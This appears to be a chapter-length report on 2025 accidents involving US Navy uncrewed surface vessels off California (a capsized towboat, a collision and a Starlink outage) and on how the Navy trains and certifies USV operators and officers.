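Many of the boats were GARCs, the type that probably hit the rowing scull in Baltimore. BlackSea builds the boat and its engine controls. The U.S. Navy says it buys the enclosures for communications and computing equipment separately, and develops autonomy software with government and industry teams. In June, some GARCs ran software from the defence contractor L3Harris and others from Anduril, a newer weapons company. L3Harris (2024) had announced that DIU had chosen it to build a prototype system for controlling hundreds or thousands of uncrewed vehicles at once.

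Buying the parts separately lets the Navy compare products and replace the software without replacing the boat, but it also adds equipment between the operator and the propeller. An operator's command on such a boat typically travels over a radio or satellite link to the autonomy software, which works out a speed and heading and passes them to the boat's own engine controls. A safety lock along the way can block the command.

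Each of these parts has its own settings. The engine controls may correctly show neutral even though a single command would make the autonomy software request full power. The operator's screen may still show that autonomy is off because no newer message has arrived. Someone who checks only one of these displays can easily conclude that the boat is safe. The McCain's crew were confused about the mode even though their consoles were a few steps apart on one bridge. In California, the people who needed to know the mode were in different places and used different companies' equipment.

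The Pentagon had known for years that its guidance in this area was thin. A 2018 presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association, listed "authorized entity controls", roughly the rules on who may command an unmanned system, among the subjects with no meaningful safety guidance or policy. The Pentagon updated its safety precepts guide in 2021 partly to support safety reviews, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022). But a towboat captain can't learn from a design guide who is able to start the engine of the boat he is towing.

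### The tow on 23 June

DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the official account from the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR). At about 3:28 p.m., a support boat was towing a USV out of Channel Islands Harbor. A preliminary investigation found that the USV received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine. The USV accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The captain went into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention.

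NAVWAR did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault, but in August The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributed it to a "human participant". NAVWAR also would not confirm that the USV was a GARC.

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a much fuller account, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The towboats were taking out GARCs that had their engines in neutral and their autonomy software off, and the software was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea. Then a GARC running L3Harris's software lurched forward. Its autonomy mode had come on, and in that mode it had to stay 80 metres away from every other object.

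The GARC sped off while still tied to the towboat, then swung from side to side in front of it until the towboat capsized. The captain had no way to control the GARC, which turned back and came towards the capsized boat at speed. Another captain, who was also towing a GARC, drove his boat into the first GARC's path to protect the man in the water. A third towboat picked the man up. The emergency lasted about three minutes.

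The 80-metre rule explains much of this. A harbour towline is normally far shorter than 80 metres, so the towboat would have been too close from the moment the software took over, and the GARC could not move far enough away without breaking the line. The software may have been working as its designers intended, but in a situation it was not meant for. The rule does not explain why the GARC turned back, and Manson says the reason remains unclear.

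Manson reports that a safety investigation traced the accident to an operator on the dock who mistakenly sent a message disabling the lock that kept the GARC out of autonomy mode. Disabling the lock should only have allowed autonomy mode, so something else must have switched it on, and Manson does not say what. If the software was set to enter autonomy mode as soon as the lock was disabled, the mistaken message was enough to start the boat.

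### Confirming that a towed boat cannot start

The drill that follows from June is to prove, before anyone attaches a towline, that the USV's engine cannot drive it:

1. With the USV tied to the dock and people clear of it, the tow crew disables propulsion using a switch on the boat itself.
2. The console operator sends a start command, and the towboat captain confirms by eye that nothing happens.
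3. The operator tells the captain by radio that nobody will send further commands during the tow.
4. After the tow, the crew enables propulsion only when the line is off and the towboat is farther away than the distance the software tries to keep.

Electricians similarly isolate a circuit and then test that it is dead. The order matters because a display reading "autonomy off" shows only the current setting.

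But the drill would have failed on 23 June if the crew had relied on the GARC's lock at the time. With the lock on, the test command would not have moved the boat, and the captain would have started the tow reasonably believing it was safe. The operator on the dock could still have removed the lock a few minutes later. Training might make that mistake less common, but preventing it from causing harm would require a change to the boat.

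The Navy halted the training for a safety stand-down, a pause to review what had gone wrong, and said it was adding safety procedures. According to Isegoria, the boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. The companies also began to share safety lessons. L3Harris said that the operator who made the mistake was not its employee and that its software had shown it could control equipment from different manufacturers. This response does not explain why one message could have this effect.

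The button is probably the most valuable of the changes because it gives the tow crew a safeguard they can reach. But a crew may now have to come alongside to press it before a mission, which would put them within arm's reach of a boat that can start. They would need a rule about who may send commands until they are clear.

The captain also needed a way to get free once the GARC began to pull. A towline pulling sideways can capsize a small towboat within seconds, which tug crews call girting. The usual defence is to release or cut the line at once, which crews can rehearse with an ordinary boat and no autonomy software.

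### The July collision

On 20 August, Reuters revealed the second accident, using videos it had obtained. During a test meant to show off the Pentagon's leading drone boats, one USV stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water.

Reuters verified the videos with two sources and matched the moving boat to a GARC numbered 096. The Maritime Executive wrote that the stalled boat looked like a Saronic Corsair. The GARC hit a wave just before the impact, rode over the Corsair's foredeck and appeared to stay on course. This suggests that neither an operator nor the GARC's software reacted to the stalled boat, although a short video cannot confirm this.

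A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both the June and July accidents. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside companies. The claim rests on this one anonymous source, and the Navy and both builders declined to comment. The public accounts do not establish who was supervising the GARC, which software was steering it, whether its collision avoidance was on, or what its operator could see. They therefore do not show whether an operator missed a chance to take over.

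The officials were concentrating on the stalled boat when the moving one hit it, much as sailors in the Navy simulator had concentrated on alarms. A stalled boat is an interesting problem that several people may start working on together, while nothing draws their attention to the boats still running normally.

The first action after a stall should therefore be to stop or turn away every USV heading towards the stalled boat. Diagnosis can wait. At 35 knots, near its top speed, a GARC covers about 18 metres a second. Suppose that a GARC at that speed needs 130 metres to stop, which assumes it slows at the same rate as the test boat in the Baltimore example. The distance it covers after the other boat stalls then depends mainly on what the operator does first:

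| Operator's first action | Time until the boat starts to slow | Total distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a stop within 5 seconds | 6 seconds, including 1 for the link | About 240 metres |
| Spends 30 seconds on the fault, then takes 5 to order a stop | 36 seconds | About 780 metres |

These figures are illustrative, since the GARC's actual speed and stopping distance in July are unknown. They show that the drill is not enough if the boats are less than 240 metres apart at that speed, because even a quick operator cannot stop in time. The test then has to rely on wider spacing, lower speed or automatic avoidance.

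Stopping a group also takes coordination. If one boat follows another at a distance of 100 metres, both travelling at 18 metres a second, and receives its stop order more than about five and a half seconds after the boat in front, it will hit that boat. A single stop command for the whole group would avoid this, but boats from rival companies may not accept the same command. If each boat has its own console, one person needs the authority to call a stop aloud, and every operator has to act on it without asking why.

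An examiner could test this by stalling one USV in a simulator without warning and recording when the other boats stop or turn clear. The time taken to restart the stalled boat should not count towards the score. Nobody was aboard either boat in the real test, but if technicians had gone alongside the Corsair to restart it, they would have been in the GARC's path.

Engineering faults almost certainly contributed to the July failure. A boat built to work in a group should detect a stationary boat ahead and receive a warning when another member of the group stops. If the onboard systems and the autonomy software were failing to exchange messages, as Reuters' source said, even a well-trained operator might have had an accurate display of one boat and a misleading display of the other.

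### The August outage

The third event became public eight months later in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026), which cited internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. A global Starlink outage during a Navy test had left two dozen USVs "bobbing off the California coast" and stopped operations for almost an hour. The Navy and SpaceX, which runs Starlink, did not respond to questions. The Pentagon's chief information officer said only that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its network.

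Jeans does not date the outage, but it was probably on 18 August, when Starlink users around the world lost service for the second time in less than a month (Combs, 2025, *Starlink users around the world report connectivity problems*). The earlier outage, on 24 July, lasted more than two hours. SpaceX blamed it on a failure of the internal software that runs its core network, according to Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025). An operator in California could not have prevented a failure of this kind.

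Starlink had already struggled to provide a solid connection during Navy tests with boats and flying drones in April 2025, because controlling several vehicles used so much data. MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), which carries the same Reuters story, quotes a Navy safety report on the tests as saying that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In the weeks before the August outage, the connection dropped intermittently during another series of tests, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

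An overloaded link calls for a different response from an outage. When a link is overloaded, the operator can turn off some video, slow the boats or stop a few of them. But the operator has to recognise the problem first, and the only sign may be video that arrives a few seconds late. Overload also undermines estimates of fan-out, which usually treat the waiting time for each boat as fixed. On a shared link, each added boat may lengthen the wait for all the others, an effect that a test with one boat would not reveal.

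Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's low cost and wide coverage outweigh the risk that an outage will disrupt an operation. That is a fair reason to buy the service, but a weaker reason to have two dozen boats at sea without a working alternative.

### What a USV does when the link fails

Designers can choose among several responses to link loss, and the right one depends on the water and the traffic:

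| Response to link loss | Where it suits | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the engine and drift | Open water with a support boat nearby | Drifting into other vessels or ashore |
| Hold position under power | Water closed to other craft | Being run down, as on Lake Erie |
| Continue along the route | Open sea, with tested collision avoidance | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Return to a set point | One boat working near its base | Several boats arriving at the same point together |

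The boats in the August test evidently stopped making progress, but Reuters does not say whether they were drifting or holding position, or whether their operators had chosen that response.

Stopping an autonomous vessel can create a hazard. In May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 USVs that used Anduril's Lattice software when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, according to a Wall Street Journal excerpt reprinted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. In the follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if the software configuration was not corrected. The Navy said it had handled the exercise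 safely. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that failures of the company's products were isolated examples across hundreds of tests.

A response that is safe for one boat may be dangerous for a group. Wind and current move different hulls at different speeds. If two boats' drift speeds differ by a quarter of a knot, they will move about 460 metres relative to each other in an hour, so a formation with 100 metres between boats will not hold.

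Newer designs aim to keep the boats working without the link. NextGen Defense describes a plan by Leidos and the software company Havoc to let vessels decide and act as a team even when communications fail. A lost link would then not stop the fleet, but the boats would be manoeuvring with nobody watching them, so their collision avoidance would have to be much better. The Navy's use of a USV with a carrier strike group makes the problem harder. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens to the drones if an attack destroys the ship controlling them.

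### Acting on link loss across a group

Lost-link drills usually involve one boat, and the natural response is to check its antenna, restart its connection and try again. In August this would have wasted the operators' time. When several boats lose their links together, the likely cause is the network, and the supervisor should tell everyone to stop working on individual boats.

The operators then need each boat's last known position, its speed and its instructions for link loss, so they can estimate where it will be in ten minutes. This information has to be on a chart or a computer that does not depend on the failed network. Support boats should go first to any USV near a shipping lane or the shore, and someone should warn nearby traffic by VHF radio. If there is a second link with limited capacity, the supervisor has to decide which boats get it.

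Restoring the connection can also be risky, because some systems may store commands during an outage and deliver them when it ends. An order to speed up could by then be an hour old. Operators should cancel any stored commands, then confirm each boat's position and mode before letting it move. If that takes two minutes a boat, one operator needs 48 minutes to restore 24 boats, nearly as long as the August outage, while four operators would need 12 minutes. A unit with enough people for normal operations may have too few to recover from an outage, which is a matter for the unit's certification more than for individual sailors' qualifications.

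An assessor could cut the network halfway through a simulator exercise, restore it 40 minutes later, and include one stored command that would drive a boat towards a support vessel. Candidates would pass if they found and cancelled the command. Operators would still need a second, independent link to regain control during an outage.

### The paused contract

After the July collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. DIU and L3Harris declined to comment on the contract, though L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Manson reported that L3Harris's software was on the GARC in June, but no public account establishes that it was steering either boat in July, and the pause is not a finding of fault. Four people told Reuters that the Navy office that buys small USVs was under review after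 a series of setbacks.

The schedule may have contributed to the accidents. Manson writes that pressure was building in June, when Replicator's deadline was less than two months away. The programme delivered hundreds of drones by August, far fewer than the thousands it had promised. The public accounts describe new safeguards after the June capsizing but none for the collision or the outage.

They also do not establish who employed the operator on the dock in June, or what training that person had. The Navy could require its own sailors to pass an exam on control authority and towing, but company staff and hired towboat captains may be working on the same boats during these tests. The captain whose boat capsized was not supervising a USV, so an operator qualification would not have covered him, although he was the person who most needed to know whether the USV's engine could start.

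## How the US Navy qualifies enlisted operators and officers

By the time of the California accidents, the Navy had spent more than a year building its own workforce for uncrewed vessels. It created an enlisted rating, Robotics Warfare Specialist, in February 2024, and has since opened a career path for officers. Recruits to the rating start with electronics, and the first two officers spent a year at a USV squadron before going to a warship to qualify, so neither path begins on a ship's bridge. Whether this order makes sense depends on how much of the supervisor's job is seamanship and how much is managing a machine.

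### Joining the rating

The U.S. Navy's *Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* (2024) made the new specialists responsible for operating and maintaining uncrewed systems and required them to have expertise in subjects such as computer vision. The rating covers aircraft, ground vehicles and undersea vehicles as well as boats, so some specialists may never supervise an uncrewed surface vessel.

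Most of the rating's first members came from other ratings. The U.S. Navy accepts applications from sailors in pay grades E-4 to E-9, roughly from junior petty officer to master chief. Applicants need a security clearance and, for direct conversion, one of seven classification codes, which record that a sailor has trained for a particular job or system. They also need a combined score of at least 222 on four sections of the military aptitude test. Every accepted combination includes arithmetic and mathematics, and the other sections cover subjects such as electronics and mechanical comprehension. These requirements are for joining the occupation rather than standing a watch, and they don't show whether an applicant can judge an encounter with a crossing ship.

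New recruits take a longer route through two schools, according to the U.S. Navy's *Establishment of Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating Fact Sheet* (2024). They first attend the "A" school for electronics technicians, which teaches the basics of that trade, and then a "C" school, which teaches a specific system or job. The Navy expected to have a dedicated robotics "A" school ready by fiscal year 2026. According to DVIDS's *Pioneers of the Future* (2025), a few sailors who had joined the Navy without an assigned occupation entered the rating through a six-week course at Carnegie Mellon University.

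Using the electronics school let the Navy start training operators before it had a dedicated USV school, and a sailor who understands radios and circuits will recognise many of the ways a USV can fail. But this background may also lead operators to look for a fault when there isn't one. The McCain's crew treated a mistaken transfer of control as a steering failure, and a technician whose boat doesn't respond to a command could easily make the same error.

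The rating has grown quickly, though less quickly than its staffing percentages suggest. On 5 December 2025 it had 396 sailors for 514 authorised posts, or 77 percent, according to the U.S. Navy's *Robotics Warfare Specialist* (2025). The U.S. Navy's *Robotics Warfare Specialist* (2026) gives 461 sailors for 452 posts on 17 July 2026, or 102 percent. The rating had gained 65 sailors, but the Navy had also cut 62 posts. If the number of posts had stayed at 514, the July figure would have been about 90 percent.

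In July, E-4 had 16 sailors for 48 authorised posts, while E-6 had 143 for 120. A new occupation that recruits from existing ones will have too many experienced people at first. The E-4 gap may close soon, because another 54 sailors were in the grades below.

The shortage ashore may matter more for training. In July the rating had 12 percent more sailors at sea than it had posts for, but it had filled only 72 percent of its posts ashore. Instructors usually work ashore, so the Navy may be short of people to teach and test new operators.

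### What the occupational standard lists

The U.S. Navy's *Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW)* (2026), the rating's occupational standard, updated in April, lists the tasks sailors should be able to do at each pay grade. It divides the tasks between specialists, who operate and repair robotic systems, and more senior managers, who supervise the specialists.

| Area | Specialist tasks | Manager tasks |
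|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 79 | 5 |
| Administration | 25 | 26 |
| Mission planning | 22 | 12 |
| Vehicle operations | 21 | 3 |
| Sensor operations | 9 | 6 |
| Post-mission analysis | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 163 | 55 |

Maintenance accounts for almost half of the specialist tasks and vehicle operations for about an eighth. The raw count exaggerates the difference because the standard splits maintenance finely. Preventive maintenance takes up eight lines, one for each kind of component, whereas piloting a vehicle of any type is a single line. Merging preventive maintenance, corrective maintenance, testing and troubleshooting into one line each would cut the maintenance list from 79 tasks to 45, which is still more than twice the number for vehicle operations.

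The count also doesn't measure how long each task takes to learn. "Pilot Robotic and Autonomous Systems" could take months of practice, while replacing a network component could take an afternoon. The standard describes repairs in much more detail than watchkeeping, but this is better evidence of what its writers thought they needed to spell out than of training time.

Several of the vehicle tasks do correspond to parts of the watch described at the start. Specialists at E-4 should be able to pilot a system, change its mission parameters, operate simulators, and "perform on-station mission turnovers/swap procedures", which would include handing a vessel to the next watch. They should also be able to monitor the system and its subsystems, such as the vehicle, the control station and auxiliary equipment. On Lake Erie, a pilot could have monitored all of these without learning that a pleasure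 boat was approaching.

Sensor operations covers monitoring the vessel's surroundings. Specialists should be able to correlate contacts from different sensors, query other ships' AIS signals, and report contacts as they appear. These skills are useful for a lookout, but an operator also needs them to gather intelligence. An operator can accurately report a fishing boat to a mission commander without considering whether the USV has to give way to it.

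Neither task list mentions the COLREGs or taking over when the autonomy fails. Specialists should be able to pilot a system and to monitor one, but the list has no task for recognizing when monitoring is no longer enough. The entries closest to seamanship are "conduct small boat evolutions" and checking navigational charts.

The standard has room for a line on the COLREGs, the rules for preventing collisions at sea, because it already includes tasks for only one kind of vehicle. It has three lines on functional check flights for uncrewed aircraft, and others on flight schedules and flight databases. There are still reasonable grounds for omitting the COLREGs, since the rating covers every kind of uncrewed vehicle, sailors who fly drones do not need these rules, and a squadron can add them when it qualifies someone for a particular watch. Takeover applies to all the vehicles, so the variety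 of vehicles does not justify omitting it.

### From the rating to a watch

Sailors in the rating need further qualification before they can supervise a USV. The U.S. Navy describes members of the community as highly specialised in the platform they work on. Its rules on re-enlistment bonuses refer to a package of job qualification requirements that sailors converting to the rating complete before receiving a classification code. Commands typically write these lists of tasks for a particular job, as one did for the San Diego operations centre in 2020.

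Requirements of this kind may well cover the COLREGs and takeover, but local lists can differ between squadrons and can omit something important, as the McCain's list omitted transfers of control between bridge stations. Listing a skill in the occupational standard would at least make it harder for every squadron to overlook it.

Under the U.S. Navy standard, specialists at E-5 conduct proficiency training, evaluate individuals and crews, and keep records of "currency, proficiency, qualifications". Managers at E-7, the rank of chief petty officer, develop the training requirements for each platform, including the tests. A chief who knows the Corsair well could therefore write the test for Corsair operators and revise it as soon as the software changes.

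That arrangement works only if the chief was properly trained on the system, unlike the chief who taught the McCain's sailors. The rating is less than three years old, so many instructors will be learning a system at about the same time as their students. A squadron could reduce the risk by having an assessor from another squadron, or from the vessel's test team, watch some of the examinations.

Besides keeping records of currency, somebody has to decide how recent an operator's experience must be. This is more pressing because sailors in the rating first spend 48 months at sea, then 36 months ashore, then 54 months at sea again. An operator who teaches or works in an office during the shore tour may return to a USV after three years and find that its controls, software and response to link loss have all changed. A short refresher on the old system could then be worse than none, since it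 would revive habits that no longer fit. The sensible rule would be to treat a returning operator as a new candidate for that vessel, while giving credit for knowledge that has not changed, such as the COLREGs.

The standard includes teamwork training. Specialists help to run a programme of crew resource management, a method from aviation in which crews practise speaking up, sharing work and checking one another's understanding. The watch on the McCain needed these skills, and so would a USV operator who takes over a vessel from someone in another building. The task list doesn't specify whether sailors practise them in a real handover or in a classroom.

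### Officers who start at the squadron

The Navy decided to place officers who specialise in USVs in the surface warfare community, under a programme called Surface Warfare Officer, Unmanned (SWO-U), rather than create a separate officer corps for robotics. In March, Davidson (2026) reported in *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet* that Ensigns Patrick Close and Andrew Xie were the first two junior officers to complete the programme's twelve-month tour at Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One, which runs the Navy's medium USVs.

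During the year they supported operations and exercises, planned missions, led sailors, and worked with companies and Navy programme offices. At the end they earned the additional qualification designator (a code on an officer's record) for Unmanned Surface System Specialists. They then went to the Basic Division Officer Course, which prepares new officers for their first ship, and from there to a warship to earn their surface warfare qualifications. Later in the programme, officers alternate between warships and USV commands, with shore postings in between, and can eventually command at sea.

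This reverses the order the Navy planned for its first operations centre, where watch officers would already have qualified in surface warfare. Starting at the squadron lets ensigns learn about the technology before they form the habits of a crewed bridge, and take some knowledge of it to their first ship. Close described his new role as a liaison between the crewed and uncrewed fleets. As more USVs sail with strike groups, destroyers will need someone aboard who knows what the USVs are likely to do.

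The order has a drawback if those officers stand watch over a USV in traffic during their first year, because they would be judging whether the software's turn was large enough before they had much experience of making such turns themselves. Davidson's account of their duties mostly covers planning, leadership and liaison, so it is weak evidence of how well the tour prepares an officer to take over a vessel. Better evidence will come when Close and Xie return to a USV command after a warship tour.

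The squadron also introduces some future officers to its work earlier. DVIDS's *Midshipmen Earn Elite ‘Blue Chip’ Assignments* (2025) reports that 25 midshipmen trained there on control software and toured the vessels in summer 2025. The aim was to familiarise them with the work, which is useful for recruiting but falls well short of a qualification.

### A badge for handling the vessel from on board

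While the Navy works out how to recognise USV operators, some are earning the Craftmaster insignia, a pin with a ship's wheel and crossed anchors that traditionally goes to sailors in charge of vessels such as tugs and landing craft. Military Times' *Navy unmanned vessel operators are now earning specialized badges* (2026) reported that sailors of Chimera Detachment Alpha were earning it. The detachment, activated in January 2026, operates the medium USVs Seahawk, Sea Hunter, Defiant, Mariner and Ranger.

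The October 2022 version of the U.S. Navy's *Craftmaster Insignia* gives enlisted sailors two main ways to qualify for the insignia. They can hold one of four classification codes, such as the one for tugmasters, or they can spend at least six months in charge of a listed craft and complete a programme of job requirements written by their command. The list runs from landing craft to two ceremonial barges but includes no unmanned surface vessels (USVs). Officials at Surface Development Group One, which oversees the USV detachments, told Military Times that the Navy had not changed the requirements but was interpreting them to cover more people.

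The argument for the craftmaster badge is that operating a medium USV "while onboard, in and out of port" takes a craftmaster's skills. For now, sailors board these vessels to bring them through harbour, where they have the view, sound and motion that a remote operator lacks. The badge is therefore good evidence that a sailor can handle a vessel from on board, but much weaker evidence that they can keep a remote watch or take over a vessel fifty miles away.

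Time at the wheel probably helps a remote supervisor. Someone who has stopped Seahawk by hand knows roughly how much distance it needs and can tell when a planned manoeuvre leaves too little. The craftmaster qualification for the yard patrol boats that midshipmen use takes dozens of hours under way, according to the U.S. Naval Academy's *Officer-in-Charge/Craftmaster Qualified Midshipmen*. That programme trains future officers, so a USV squadron may require more or less time.

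Officials expect future medium USVs to enter and leave port by themselves, which would remove both the grounds for awarding the pin and the operators' most regular practice in handling the vessel. A squadron would then have to schedule that practice, perhaps by having operators steer a vessel into port manually once a month, or accept that they will know its handling only from a simulator.

The officials also said they were developing a designation for USV operators, separate from the Craftmaster pin. It had not appeared by mid-March 2026. That month, the two ensigns completed their tour and earned a designator as system specialists. The difference in names may matter, because "operator" ought to mean that the holder has controlled a vessel, while "specialist" can also cover planning and liaison. Such designators normally go to officers, so the Navy may also need an equivalent for the enlisted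 sailors who do much of the operating.

Military Times reported that Lieutenant Miles Graham, who commands the detachment, told a panel at the Surface Navy Association's symposium that he wanted sailors who were proud to operate a USV and felt responsible for it when it came back. That is a good reason to award a pin now, but a tugmaster and a USV operator can wear the same one, so a watch supervisor who sees it should ask what the wearer did to earn it.

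### Certifying a squadron before it deploys

The Navy now has at least two squadrons for uncrewed surface vessels (USVs). Squadron One has the medium USVs and 145 sailors, according to *USVRON-1 earns second consecutive Unit Tactics Award* (Davidson, 2026). The Navy set up Squadron Three in May 2024 to run the small GARCs.

A crewed warship normally starts preparing for deployment with unit-level training, when the crew works through the basic mission areas and earns its certifications. It then trains with the rest of its strike group. The certifications earned in unit-level training had lapsed on many ships in Japan by 2017. USV units seem to follow at least part of this pattern. A Navy photograph published with Davidson's article on the two ensigns shows Close with USV Division 12 during unit-level training off San Diego in November 2025. The occupational standard also makes managers responsible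 for pre-deployment work-ups, the exercises that prepare a unit to leave.

Assessing USV units the way crewed ships are assessed would leave some gaps. A destroyer is controlled from on board, so its assessors do not have to test the loss of a remote control link. Assessors of a USV unit would need to watch the people actually on the watch bill lose contact with several vessels, transfer control to another station and recover. They would also need to decide what they were certifying when a vessel sails with a strike group while its operators are ashore or on another ship. If an accompanying destroyer may take control of the vessel, the assessment should also include the destroyer's watchstanders.

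Squadron One won its parent group's Unit Tactics Award for 2025, its second in a row, partly for tactical proficiency and readiness. The award reflects its superiors' good opinion, but it compares the squadron with other units in the group, and the best unit in a group can still fall short of the fixed standard that certification requires.

### The new center at Little Creek

On 24 September 2026, the Navy opened the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center at Little Creek, Virginia. In April, the Navy's top admiral, Daryl Caudle, was still only considering the idea, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy considers new Warfighting Development Center for robotic and autonomous systems*. The Navy has similar centers for aviation and for surface and mine warfare, which develop tactics and train people to use them.

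*Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* (Harper, 2026) lists the center's three missions as developing ways to fight with uncrewed systems, training sailors, and fielding and testing new technology. *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026) reports that training comes first. The center, under Rear Admiral Melvin Smith, answers to U.S. Fleet Forces Command, while a separate office buys the systems and sets their technical standards.

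The center exists partly because the Navy's work on autonomy had developed in separate communities. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), an unclassified version of a 2025 report, found that the Navy still organised its requirements, money and purchasing by domain (air, surface or undersea) and by platform. GAO examined how the Navy develops and buys technology, so its findings do not directly concern operators. But if training is divided in the same way, a boat squadron might never hear what an undersea unit has learned about dealing with a lost link.

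A shared center could fix that. After the tow accident in California, for example, it could write one procedure for proving that an engine cannot start and send it to every squadron, whichever company built the boat. Harper reports that the center will turn operational experience into training, procedures and standards for the whole fleet, and will test systems where communications are poor or absent. Engineers would learn from those tests how a vessel behaves when the link fails. If the center also records what the operators do, it could learn which drills work.

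The center's most direct connection with qualification is a framework for advanced tactical instruction. In its announcement, published by Seapower Magazine as *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026), the Navy calls this framework "necessary to certify and deploy" the new platforms. Two weeks later, the first carrier strike group to include a medium USV left port. Some arrangement for approving that deployment must already have existed, and the center can hardly have had time to shape it.

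Caudle wants sailors who are "technically proficient, tactically fluent, and confident employing these systems in combat". This is a natural aim for a warfighting center, but the experiments on automation found that people often trust it too much, and a course designed to build confidence could make this worse. Sailors need to see the software fail during training, ideally several times and without warning, so that their confidence matches what the software can do. The center's emphasis on combat could also take training time away from duller tasks, such as keeping a lookout on the way to the exercise area, even though all the USV accidents described so far happened in peacetime.

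### When the vessel carries weapons

Separate training rules apply to armed vessels. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, required the Navy and the other services to establish training for systems that use autonomy to select or engage targets, and to review that training periodically. Operators and commanders had to understand how the autonomy worked and its limits under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The services also had to certify that operators had trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics, so that operators could exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

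The directive set no syllabus, number of hours or pass mark. It also excluded unarmed platforms, such as a USV carrying only cameras, radar or cargo. A sailor might therefore need certification under the directive to supervise an armed boat but not the same boat unarmed, even though a collision with either would be equally dangerous to a passing yacht.

The weapons directive's central requirement, that operators understand the limits of a system's autonomy, would also suit unarmed vessels. An operator who had to show that understanding would have known not to assume that the SP-48's "adapted hold" would avoid traffic. A towing crew's supervisor would have had to know about the GARC's 80-metre rule. The Navy could apply the same requirement to navigation software through its own qualification standards, without waiting for the directive to change.

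### Ship handlers or technicians

One argument for putting trained ship handlers in charge is that a supervisor has to recognise a developing collision early, know which vessel should give way, and judge whether the software is doing enough in response. Officers and experienced boat crews learn this by watching many ordinary encounters. Someone who knows the software thoroughly can see that it has ordered a five-degree turn and still not realise that the turn is too small for the other ship to notice.

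Supporters of this view can also point to the law. The COLREGs apply to a USV as they do to a destroyer, and a navy would struggle to defend letting someone who had never learned them properly supervise a watch. The officer programme alternates officers between warships and USV commands out of a similar belief that experience at sea is useful even to someone who will spend much of a career ashore.

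The case for technicians is that a USV supervisor often has to work out what the machine is doing before seamanship is useful. Sailors and officers on the McCain's bridge could not find the steering. In California, the danger came from a safety lock, a software mode and a shared satellite network. A ship handler who doesn't know that a restored link may deliver old commands could reconnect and send a boat straight at a support vessel.

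Small detachments strengthen that argument, because a few sailors who take a small USV to a remote harbour may have nobody else to operate or repair it. *Where Robots Dare* (Sanders, 2025) quotes Christian Butler, a chief at Squadron Three and former electronics technician, as saying that a robotics specialist has to be "technically savvy and also to operate the system you just fixed."

The occupational standard describes technicians more than operators. It matches the specialists to the civilian occupation of "Robotics Technician" and the managers to computer and information systems managers, although the Pentagon's job code classes the specialists as operators of uncrewed vehicles. None of these classifications is a mariner's occupation, but that may simply be because sailors in the rating also fly aircraft.

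Experiments do not settle the matter. In the Norwegian ferry trials, licensed navigators did no better than video game players, which suggests that a licence alone does not make someone good at taking over control. But the ferries were slow and the encounters simple, so the navigators had little chance to use their expertise. The trials also did not test technicians' skills, since the video game players were not technicians and nobody had to diagnose a faulty link.

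For a medium USV with an operations centre, the Navy can probably put a ship handler and a technician on the same watch, as the larger Dutch team did with its technical analyst ashore. The ship handler should decide when to take over in traffic, because there may be no time to finish the diagnosis. The technician should be able to stop a restart or a transfer of control that looks unsafe. Each needs to know enough about the other's job to understand a warning, and they need to practise disagreeing in a simulator before they have to do it under pressure on a real watch.

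A small GARC detachment may have only one person at the controls, and that person has to pass both kinds of test. Requiring both would lengthen training and leave fewer qualified operators, at least at first. The alternative is to restrict technicians to closed or empty water until they have enough ship-handling practice.

Caudle's plans may eventually change who needs the training. He wrote that robotic warfare "cannot remain the expertise of a small community", according to Harper. If ordinary destroyer crews begin to supervise the USVs that sail with them, most of the new supervisors will be ship handlers who have never repaired a drone. They will know the COLREGs but will need to learn each vessel's modes, its response to link loss and the limits of its sensors. They will also have their own ship to run, so the Navy would have to decide whether bridge watchstanders can supervise a USV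 alongside their other duties or whether it needs a dedicated watchstander.

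## Experiments in training operators

The Robotics Warfare Specialist rating had no school of its own when it began. The Office of Naval Research, which funds the Navy's scientific work, therefore paid Carnegie Mellon University to build a course for the new specialists and test whether it worked.

The university started from two courses it already taught. One trains robotics technicians, mostly for manufacturing, in mechanics, electronics, fabrication, software and fitting the parts together. The other, AI User, teaches people who don't write software to use machine learning and recognise its mistakes. Snyder (2024) reports in *Robotics Academy, Navy Partner on Effective Training Program* that the team then wrote new lessons around the Navy's needs.

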